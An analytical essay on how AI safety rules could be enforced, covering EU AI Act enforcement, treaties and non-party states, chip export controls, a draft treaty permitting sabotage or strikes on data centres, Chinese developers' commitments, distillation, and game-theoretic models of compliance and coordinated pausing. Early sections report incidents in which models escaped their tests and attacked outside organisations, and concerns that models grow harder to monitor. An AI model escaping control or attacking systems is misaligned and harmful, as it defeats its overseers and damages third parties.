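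Most recipients seem to have replied. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has not announced any fines for failing to reply, or said what the replies contained.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke out of tests and attacked other organisations, and whether the attacks had affected anyone in the EU. In November it asked for more information, including how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Both companies replied. The Commission now plans to open formal proceedings against them in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic,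 OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, the Commission says it has only sent requests and is assessing the answers.

Both companies signed the whole code, but signing has not protected them from scrutiny. There is also no public sign that the Commission has pursued Meta harder because it refused. This is reassuring for anyone who worried that the code would protect its signatories from scrutiny, but it also gives the next developer less reason to sign.

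### Models that escape before release

The case against OpenAI and Anthropic may turn on whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers conclude that it can't apply to the summer's incidents. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, complained that the exemption leaves Europeans unprotected, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

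The Commission disagrees. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official said it would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources argued instead that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The official's reading is sensible as policy, because it would be strange if a developer avoided all responsibility by losing control of a model a week before selling it. It is harder to reconcile with the text, because the exemption depends on whether the provider has placed the model on the market, and losing control of a model does not do that. The Commission would have a stronger case if one of the models involved was already on sale in Europe, or if it could trace the escape to a company-wide safety process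 that also covers models on sale. Until a court decides, a developer that trains dangerous models but releases none has a fair argument that the Act does not apply to it.

### Staff and politics

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team. By October it had about 125, according to press reports. Even if both teams worked only on the requests, they would have just over two people for each company that received one. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

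The office has outside help, including a panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also file formal complaints about its provider. But many of the hardest duties still depend on providers' own reports, as campaign groups pointed out in an open letter to EU leaders in November. The groups wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. Four months into enforcement, the Commission had got as far as sending letters. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, had said in July that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

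Pressure from Washington gives the Commission a reason to be cautious. When it announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". In December 2025 the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen the EU's digital laws, from entering the country.

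So far the pressure hasn't stopped the European Commission. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 and went ahead with its case against Google. But Trump may care more about AI than about search results or X's blue ticks, and nobody will know how firm the Commission is until it has to decide whether to fine an American AI laboratory or take its model off the market.

The American government can also obstruct enforcement more directly. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export-control orders, one of which made the company suspend two models in June. An EU official admitted that such a delay could happen again. European law can require a provider to hand over its model for evaluation, but the provider will usually obey its own government if that government forbids it.

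### A provider with nothing in Europe

A provider from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there before it releases a model. The representative keeps the documentation and deals with the AI Office, so the Commission has someone to contact. But the representative is little help in collecting money from the provider, since it may be a small firm that represents dozens of clients and holds none of their assets.

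Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, shows how hard it can be to enforce a law against a foreign company. Between 2022 and 2024 regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million for collecting photographs of Europeans from the internet. Clearview had no office in the EU and argued that European law did not apply to it. It is not known to have paid. American courts generally won't collect another country's fines, and Clearview had few European customers to lose.

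A regulator can sometimes work through intermediaries instead. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. By then the app was no longer in the Italian app stores of Apple and Google, which have a great deal to lose in Europe, although people could still use the website. Working through intermediaries would be more effective against a developer that sells to consumers than against one that supplies a few businesses directly.

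### Leaving the market

A developer can also escape the Act by not selling in Europe. In 2023, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks after the data protection authority ordered it to stop using Italians' data. It restored the service after making changes the authority wanted. In 2024, Meta withheld from users in the EU some Llama models that could process images, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulators. No frontier developer is known to have left the EU altogether because of the AI Act.

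Whether a developer should leave the EU market depends on how much it sells there. Tarn earns $1 billion a year in the EU. If the Act forced it to delay two models a year by thirty days, at $200 million each, staying would cost it $400 million, which is less than the $1 billion it would lose by leaving. If only 5% of its $4 billion in sales were European, leaving would cost it just $200 million, so it would leave. The Act's power over foreign developers therefore depends on Europe remaining a rich market for AI.

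If a developer left the EU market, its model could still harm Europeans. Someone in another country could use it to attack a hospital in Lyon, or the model might attack one without being asked. The Commission would also lose its main source of information about the developer. It therefore has a reason to be lenient with developers that might leave, and they presumably know this.

### Weights that people already have

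An open licence does not exempt a provider from the Act. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that it can spare the provider some of the documentation, but not if the model carries systemic risk. If Meta released such a model openly, it would have the same duties to test it and reduce its risks as OpenAI has for one it keeps on its own computers.

After a breach, the Commission can order Meta to take down its download page, but other people's copies remain. A European company that builds a product on one of those copies also has duties, and under the Commission's guidelines, a company that heavily modifies the model may become its provider. Someone who runs an unmodified copy for private purposes has no such duties.

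The Commission may have some warning before a release, because a provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the systemic-risk threshold, which can happen during training. If it then found prima facie evidence that the provider had skipped its risk assessment, it could block the release with an interim measure. It would have only weeks to obtain and assess that evidence with its existing staff. It would also depend on the provider sending the notice. A developer with no assets in Europe could send nothing and upload the weights from its home country, and the Commission could not then collect a fine or recall the model.

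## Developers whose home state stays out

A foreign regulator may be unable to fine a developer that uploads dangerous weights from its home country, but that country's government could search the developer's offices, freeze its accounts or cut off its electricity. International law does not bind companies directly, as Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* points out, so an international agreement on AI would have to work through home governments, some of which may not want to join.

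The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the main rules on treaties. A treaty binds the states that join it, and they cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. It creates no duties for any other state unless that state expressly accepts them in writing.

Suppose thirty countries agree to ban training runs above 10^26 operations, and each passes a law that holds its own developers to the limit. A developer called Tarn is based in Norra, a country that refuses to join. Norra has no duty to pass such a law, so Tarn can use ten times that much computation in a training run without breaking any rule at home.

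Norra could accept some duties without joining. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear sites under a separate agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar arrangement with Taiwan for AI, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips.

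A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. The United States took on this duty in 2024 when it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, the first binding treaty on the risks of AI. The duty is light because the convention sets no limits on training.

A treaty rule can also bind states outside the treaty if it becomes customary law, meaning that states generally follow it and believe they are legally required to. The United States has not ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties but accepts much of it as custom. No custom yet limits the training of AI models, and a state that objects to a new custom from the start is usually not bound by it.

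The UN Security Council could impose a duty on Norra without asking it again, because every UN member has agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. In 2004 the Council required all states to outlaw helping terrorists obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But the United States and China, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, can each veto a resolution.

### The duty to prevent harm

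A state that joins no agreement still owes other states some care over what happens on its territory. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for damage that smelter fumes had done to land in the United States. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the deaths of 44 British sailors whose ships had struck mines in Albanian waters, because Albania knew about the mines and gave no warning.

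Lawyers call this duty due diligence. It applies if the state knows of the danger and could reasonably act on it, according to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. The state must then make its best effort but doesn't have to succeed.

Suppose Tarn's AI agents are breaking into hospital computers in France. If France sends Norra the evidence, Norra can no longer claim it didn't know, and the obvious remedy is to order Tarn to switch the agents off. A dangerous training run is a harder case because nobody has been harmed yet, and Norra may honestly believe that nobody will be.

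It is also unclear whether the duty covers computers. A group of government experts at the UN agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online, but called this a voluntary norm. Kenny (2023), in *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law*, argues that courts have applied due diligence only as part of a more specific rule, such as the right of ships to pass through Albania's waters, and that no such rule yet exists for cyberspace. Just Security is more optimistic, but claims only that states "arguably" have a duty of care over AI agents. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, took up the subject in 2025, and its first report on it, in April 2026, acknowledged that the law is unclear.

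*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. It bases this duty first on the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to protect people as well as not to kill them. It also relies on the precautionary principle, under which a state should not delay action to prevent serious and irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain.

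This argument would cover every state, whatever treaties it had joined. But Druzin and his colleagues accept that lawyers still debate the precise content of the precautionary principle, and that experts disagree on how likely extinction is. A government that thinks the risk is negligible will deny having any duty. The duty also doesn't specify whether a government that accepts it should stop training runs at 10^25 operations or at 10^27.

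The International Court of Justice took a similar step on climate change in 2025, when it advised that the customary duty to prevent serious harm to the climate applies to all states, including those outside the climate treaties. A court would find it harder to do the same for AI, because AI researchers are much further from agreement than climate scientists.

Winning a case might not help much either. The court can hear a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and it cannot collect the money it awards. It ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000, and Albania did not settle the debt until the 1990s. The duty is more useful for justifying pressure, because a state injured by a breach may respond with countermeasures, such as suspending its own obligations under a trade agreement.

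### Trade limits

Thirty countries cannot impose a treaty on Norra, but they can agree to trade less with it. The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. *Article 4*, the protocol's rule on non-parties, published by the UN Environment Programme, required each party to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. The parties also agreed to ban imports from non-parties of listed products containing the chemicals, and to stop subsidising exports to non-parties of equipment for making the chemicals.

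The rule had two features that an AI treaty could copy. First, a non-party that proved it was complying fully, and supplied the data, could trade as if it had joined. This would suit a government that was willing to follow the rules but not to be seen signing them. Second, a country that had accepted limits on only some chemicals counted as a non-party only for the rest.

Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. How much the trade rule contributed is unclear, because a fund also paid poorer countries' costs and chemical companies found affordable substitutes. An AI treaty might offer a share of computing power instead of money, but a government that wants the world's most capable model will not find a substitute for it.

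Trager and colleagues (2023) proposed a version for AI. An international organisation would certify countries, instead of individual companies, if their laws met agreed standards and they enforced those laws. Certified countries could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. In a stronger version, a country would have to write this ban into law to be certified.

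GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* cites several models for such a regime, including the UN bodies for aviation and shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks are suspicious of customers from listed countries, so governments try hard to get off the list, but Iran and North Korea have stayed on it for years.

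A ban on goods made with foreign AI would be hard to apply. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for a banned coolant, but cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it. The Montreal parties faced the same problem with products, such as electronics, that were made with ozone-damaging chemicals but no longer contained any. They considered banning these products, but decided in 1993 that it was not feasible. A ban on AI services would be easier to apply, since a government can forbid companies to buy subscriptions from Tarn.

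If Tarn earns most of its money in the thirty countries, it will probably lobby Norra to join. Otherwise, it may not care whether Norra joins. Weights that Tarn gives away are even harder to exclude, because no country can stop them at its border and a ban would not reduce Tarn's revenue.

Norra could also challenge the ban at the World Trade Organization, whose members promise not to discriminate against one another. The thirty countries would rely on exceptions for health and security. No country ever brought such a case against the Montreal Protocol, which is encouraging, but few governments wanted to be seen defending the chemicals it restricted. Instead of bringing a case, Norra might retaliate against the thirty countries' exports.

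The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants a global halt to superintelligence research, sees another purpose for import bans. A careless developer in a non-party state has lower costs and can undercut careful ones elsewhere, which then lobby their own governments not to join. MIRI argues that an import ban would protect the careful companies from this competition and would be worth having even if it never persuaded the non-party state to join. The ban would still raise costs for businesses in the countries that imposed it, because they would lose access to cheaper models. Few countries could afford such a ban if the non-party state were the United States.

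### Withholding chips

Chips are a better target than finished products because so few companies can make them. MIRI points out that American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips and that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. Two Korean companies and one American company dominate the supply of the fast memory the chips need.

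Scher and colleagues at MIRI built their draft agreement around this bottleneck. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require inspections of every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under that version, requests to sell AI chips to non-parties would face a presumption of denial. The chips a non-party already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

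Losing access to American components can devastate a company, as it did the Chinese telecoms company ZTE before it settled with Washington in 2018. But suppliers and their governments also lose money when they refuse to sell. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the United States.

Nuclear suppliers had a similar problem with India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. From 1992 the main suppliers refused to sell it reactors and fuel unless it opened all its nuclear sites to inspectors. In 2008 they gave India an exemption, although it kept its weapons and left its military sites closed. Norra might reasonably expect the suppliers to give way if it became important enough.

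The draft's low limit on training also makes it vulnerable to small leaks of chips. The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to finish a run in 100 days, and what they would cost at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. It assumes that each chip runs at half its peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second.

| Size of training run | Where the figure comes from | H100s needed | Cost of chips |
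|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | The draft agreement's ban | About 230 | $7 million |
| 10^25 operations | The EU's presumption of systemic risk | About 2,300 | $73 million |
| 10^26 operations | California's definition of a frontier model | About 23,000 | $730 million |

A developer could smuggle 230 chips without much difficulty, but would find it hard to smuggle 23,000 and power them all in one place. The first row will matter more over time, because Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take only about 10^24 a little over four years from now. For this reason, they would also ban research into more efficient training, and they think an agreement becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait.

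### Sabotage and force

The same draft sets out what its members may do if trade and chip controls fail. A member with credible evidence that any state or company is working towards superintelligence, or is about to, could take "Protective Actions". Except in an emergency, it should first try sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It could then sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres.

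Under the draft, these actions must be necessary and proportionate, and may not aim to take territory or change a government. The attacking state must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate. A state that leaves the agreement gives a year's notice, surrenders or disables its large chip clusters, and remains a possible target.

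Scher and colleagues list as precedents the sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked many of its centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that states use force to stop dangerous technology, but not that the law allows it. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

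The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen. A training run is neither, even if its result might one day kill people. The members' promise not to treat a strike as aggression doesn't bind a non-party, which could treat the strike as an act of war. The draft invokes the Charter's right of self-defence on the grounds that the speed and scale of the danger may require acting early. That would be a large extension of the right, and other governments could use it to justify attacks that have nothing to do with AI.

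The paper's better reply is that powerful states will act anyway if they feel threatened, so it is safer to write down the conditions in advance. Potential targets would know what to avoid, and members could condemn an attack that broke the rules. This is a sensible way to restrain members, but it doesn't make an attack lawful.

Another objection is that a strike could start a war, perhaps a nuclear one. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone who builds superintelligence with current methods will destroy humanity, including themselves. On their website, they answer the question *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* by arguing that no government that understood the danger would want to build superintelligence, and that a government that didn't understand it would still be afraid to defy a coalition of great powers. They accept that force, and even war,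 may be necessary as a last resort.

This reply depends on governments agreeing about the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a country might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and a 5% chance of extinction. Such a government is the most likely to stay out, and may regard the coalition's threats as an attempt to keep it poor. The coalition could also act on wrong evidence. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it said was linked to nerve gas, but it never convincingly proved the link. Outsiders may find it even harder to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary computing.

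The threat would be most credible against small countries. The United States and China could each absorb a strike and respond with nuclear weapons, so the draft makes them the founding members and gives each a veto over inspections and other decisions. The draft acknowledges that neither was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. If both joined, the coalition could probably stop everyone else. If China stayed out, its rivals could rely only on trade, access to chips and persuasion to influence it.

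### What Chinese developers have promised

Some Chinese developers have agreed to existing norms. Zhipu, 01.AI and Minimax signed the Seoul pledges, though none had published a safety framework by late 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, did not sign.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed a separate set of safety commitments drawn up by the government-backed AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find flaws, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. The commitments resemble the White House pledges of 2023 more than the Seoul ones, because they set no thresholds at which a company must stop.

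Chinese law is more demanding in some ways. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public an AI service that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical standard describes the tests, which require a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. The authorities can take a service offline without first winning a lawsuit, and California's attorney general would find it difficult to do the same.

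But these rules mainly cover content, such as material that threatens the state or discriminates against a group. They do not require a company to test whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape the company's control. They also exempt models that a company has not offered to the public in China, so a developer can train a very dangerous model and use it internally without registering it. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. China's government could close the gap in its own rules by decree if it came to share the concern about such models.

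Chinese developers showed little sign of slowing down in autumn 2026, while American executives were talking about pacing and asking for stricter rules. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights twelve days later. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba followed in mid-November with Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled the best American models. These releases are weak evidence of what Chinese developers would do under a mutual agreement. Companies plan releases months ahead, and the calls came from rivals in the lead, which gave developers that were behind good reason to suspect that a pause would keep them there.

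Moonshot did show some restraint of its own. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement.

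No treaty required Moonshot to do this, and it had not signed the Seoul pledges. It may have worried about criminals using its model, losing foreign customers, or sanctions. Whatever the reason, it followed part of a norm that its government had never accepted. The restraint is fragile because Moonshot made no promise about its next model, and anyone who downloads the weights can train the missing material back in. It is also easy to overrate, since the filtered model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

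### The distillation dispute

American developers have also tried to bind Chinese ones by contract. Training a model on the answers of a stronger one, called distillation, is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use its model Claude to train a competing model. The company also does not sell access in China.

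In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By its count, Minimax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic said the companies had reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

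These figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in explaining its rivals' success this way. US agencies took up the issue in a September 2026 advisory. China denied the accusation and made one of its own against the United States. No court or neutral body has examined either side's evidence.

If Anthropic is right, the dispute shows that a contract gives little protection against a customer who hides their identity. Each account holder accepted the terms, so there was some form of consent. But Anthropic would have to prove who was behind the accounts, and that a reseller's promise also bound the reseller's client. It would then have to put a value on its loss. If it won in California, it would need a Chinese court to enforce the judgment, and Chinese courts have rarely enforced American ones.

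Anthropic's practical remedy was to close the accounts, which required no lawsuit. It could also ask new customers for proof of identity, though extra checks annoy honest customers and drive some to competitors. A distiller that loses its accounts can open more through another reseller, and it keeps the answers it has collected. The contract may still be useful against resellers, because many of them have money and customers in countries whose courts would enforce it.

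Distillation also makes withholding chips less effective. A developer that trains its own model on answers from a rival's model needs fewer experiments, and so less computing power, to reach the same level.

### Smuggled and domestic chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have brought many in. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s in one place, they could complete six training runs of 10^26 operations every 100 days. But they went to many buyers, who may struggle to get repairs and software support. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believed smuggling was happening.

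A developer can rent chips in a third country, such as Malaysia, and send its data there, so it may not need to smuggle any. MIRI's proposal covers this through inspections of how the coalition's own chips are used, but current export controls were designed mainly to stop goods at a border.

Chinese chips are improving but in short supply. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which belongs to xAI's parent company. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's chips were already handling substantial traffic for one of its models. Answering users' questions is easier to move to new chips than training a frontier model, so this does not show that DeepSeek could do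 without Nvidia.

The restrictions have not kept Chinese developers far behind. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. This doesn't prove that the restrictions failed, because without them Chinese companies might be even closer, or ahead. But a coalition that hoped to stop China's developers by withholding chips would need much tighter controls, and each new Huawei factory would make those controls less effective.

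A partial shortage of chips could still help in a negotiation. A Chinese developer that can get chips only through smugglers pays more for them, waits longer and cannot plan its next data centre with confidence. It might accept inspections in exchange for a legal supply, provided its government allowed the inspectors in. The offer is most valuable while Huawei cannot meet demand, so a government that intends to make it has reason to do so soon.

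## When keeping the promise pays

A Chinese developer that received a legal supply of chips in return for accepting inspections would keep its promise only while the chips were worth more to it than whatever the inspections stopped it from doing. Any self-enforcing promise holds only while the party that made it gains more by keeping it than by breaking it, and simple algebra shows how large the rewards and penalties have to be.

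### Staying out, complying or cheating

Suppose a group of governments and companies agrees on a set of safety norms. Tarn can stay out, join and comply, or join and cheat. Six quantities matter:

- V is the value of joining, such as easier access to chips or customers.
- C is the cost of complying, such as sales lost while a model waits for tests.
- p is the chance that Tarn pays a penalty if it cheats.
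- q is the chance that it pays the penalty although it complied, because an inspector made a mistake.
- L is the size of the penalty.
- S is the loss that members impose on outsiders, for example by refusing to buy from them.

| Choice | What Tarn can expect |
|---|---|
| Stay out | −S |
| Join and comply | V − C − qL |
| Join and cheat | V − pL |

Complying beats cheating if V − C − qL > V − pL, which simplifies to (p − q)L > C. Complying beats staying out if V + S > C + qL.

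The value of joining does not appear in the first condition. If members get chips or prestige however they behave, those benefits attract signatories but give them no reason to comply. A benefit discourages cheating only if a member can lose it by cheating, in which case it is counted in L.

Suppose, for illustration, that complying costs a developer $30 million and joining is worth $10 million. Inspectors penalise a cheat 25% of the time and an honest developer 5% of the time. To deter cheating, the penalty must exceed $30 million ÷ (0.25 − 0.05) = $150 million, which is five times the cost of complying and 150 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

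At a penalty of 16, an honest member expects to lose 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 to inspectors' mistakes, so its losses from joining total 3.8. Since membership is worth 1, Tarn will join only if outsiders lose more than 2.8.

Suppose Tarn keeps few assets within anyone's reach, so nobody can take more than 8 from it. The only remedy is to catch cheating more often. For (p − 0.05) × 8 to exceed 3, the chance of a penalty, p, must rise above 0.425.

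Inspectors' mistakes matter too. If they penalised honest developers 15% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 30, and with a penalty of 31, outsiders would have to lose more than 6.65. Tarn's lawyers should probably ask how often inspectors make mistakes before asking about the size of the fine.

If governments punish outsiders without checking on members, developers will sign commitments they don't keep. With a penalty of 8, a 25% chance of incurring it and a loss of 3 for outsiders, Tarn can expect −3 if it stays out, −2.4 if it signs and complies, and −1 if it signs and cheats, so it will sign and cheat.

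### Rivals that deal with each other again

A rival can also punish a broken promise by breaking its own. Suppose Tarn and a competitor have each promised to hold every new model for thirty days of testing. Each earns c per round while both keep the promise. If one breaks it, that developer earns d once, then the arrangement collapses and both earn n per round.

Let w be the weight Tarn gives the next round compared with this one, which reflects both Tarn's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Keeping the promise forever is worth c ÷ (1 − w), and breaking it is worth d + wn ÷ (1 − w). Keeping it is at least as good if w is at least (d − c) ÷ (d − n).

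Suppose, again for illustration, that c = 6 and n = 2. If one betrayal earns 10, Tarn keeps its promise as long as w is at least 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. If one betrayal earns 30, because releasing the model early would give Tarn a decisive lead, w must be at least 24 ÷ 28, or about 0.86. A developer that values next year's profits at 90% of this year's, and sees a 60% chance that the race will still be going by then, has a w of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so it would keep its promise in the first case but fall well short of the threshold in the second.

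A decisive lead can do more damage than this, because a developer that has won may no longer care whether its rivals cooperate with it. In the formula, n rises towards c, and once it reaches c, no weight below 1 is high enough. Tarn is then in the position of Hobbes's Fool considering whether to seize a kingdom.

Real developers may be close to the second case. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027. An executive who believes this has reason to think that the next model is enormously valuable and that few rounds remain. This belief makes a promise to slow down seem urgent, but it also gives others less reason to trust that the executive will keep it.

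Slow detection also makes keeping the promise less attractive. If the competitor takes two rounds to notice the betrayal, Tarn collects d twice, and w² rather than w must reach the threshold. The required weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.71 in the first case and from 0.86 to about 0.93 in the second.

The economist Thomas Schelling suggested a partial remedy in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two people may each be willing to give a large sum to charity if the other does, but afraid to go first. If they split the gift into many small ones, each can test the other's good faith while risking only a small sum. Developers could similarly agree to a two-week delay before they attempt a six-month one. This keeps d small, but it doesn't help if a single training run could decide the race.

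Schelling argued more broadly that people can gain by giving up their freedom to act. Companies benefit from their legal right to be sued, because without it nobody would lend to them or sign a contract with them. He also imagined a kidnapper who would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim can't make a believable promise of silence unless he gives the kidnapper something to hold over him, such as evidence of a crime the victim has committed. A developer that wants its rivals' trust likewise has to hand over something it would hate to lose, preferably a deposit.

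### Voluntary commitments in a simulated race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) uses evolutionary game theory to study developers racing to dominate an application of AI. In such models, strategies that earn more tend to spread because players copy them. A developer can take safety precautions, which slow it down, or take risks to get ahead.

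The paper first considers a rule that punishes all risk-taking. Such a rule can leave society worse off, because in some races the danger is small and faster progress is worth having. The paper then considers a voluntary arrangement, in which developers can either enter a binding agreement to act safely and face sanctions if they break it, or stay out and do as they please. In a short race, this arrangement led to the socially better outcome in every scenario, whether the other developers or an institution imposed the sanctions.

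This supports a voluntary code with penalties for signatories who cheat. The White House pledges of 2023 were voluntary but had no such penalties. But the result concerns short races and assumes that someone can detect and punish cheating, which is the hardest part in practice. In the model, developers that stay out can also take whatever risks they like, which is a poor policy if one outsider's accident could kill thousands of people who had no part in the race.

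### Why large agreements tend to shrink

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, asked in 1994 how many countries would stay in an agreement that nobody could enforce. He called an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He concluded that many countries will join if the agreement achieves little more than they would have achieved without it, but that usually only a few will stay when there is a lot to gain from cooperating.

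Suppose there are six developers, and each one that waits thirty days loses 3 units of value but makes the world safer by an amount worth 1.25 units to each of the six. No developer would wait alone, because it would lose 3 units and gain only 1.25. If all six wait, each gains a net 6 × 1.25 − 3 = 4.5 units.

But the other five developers would carry on without the sixth, so the sixth can leave and still get a benefit of 6.25 without contributing. Members have the same reason to leave when there are five of them or four. With three members, each gains only 0.75, but none has a reason to leave, because the remaining two would be contributing 3 each for a benefit of 2.5 and would quit. The agreement therefore ends up with half the developers, and each member gets a sixth of what it would gain if all six took part.

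Members can prevent this by penalizing outsiders. Leaving saves a developer 3 and loses it 1.25 in safety, so any penalty above 1.75 removes the temptation. Barrett thought the Montreal Protocol's trade rule worked roughly this way. The threat has to be believable, though, and refusing to buy from an outsider also hurts the buyer. A hospital group might not give up the best available model to defend a testing norm. AI developers also face a stronger temptation than in the example, since an outsider wins customers from the members while they wait.

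### Pledges to slow down if others do

A developer that will not slow down alone can still promise to do so if others join it. In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a scheme for this, called coordinated pausing. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes how it would work:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
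2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and look for ways to reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step prevents rivals from overtaking a developer while it looks for the cause of its model's failure, so the developer has less reason to hide a bad result. But a developer that is behind could be tempted to report a failure to halt the leaders, so somebody independent would have to run the tests.

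Anthropic endorsed the general idea in June 2026. Its research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same. It wanted well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions. It added that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder, had told an interviewer at Davos in January that he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined.

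OpenAI's statements are vaguer. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Altman said in a podcast that developers "may have to pace" AI to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September OpenAI called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

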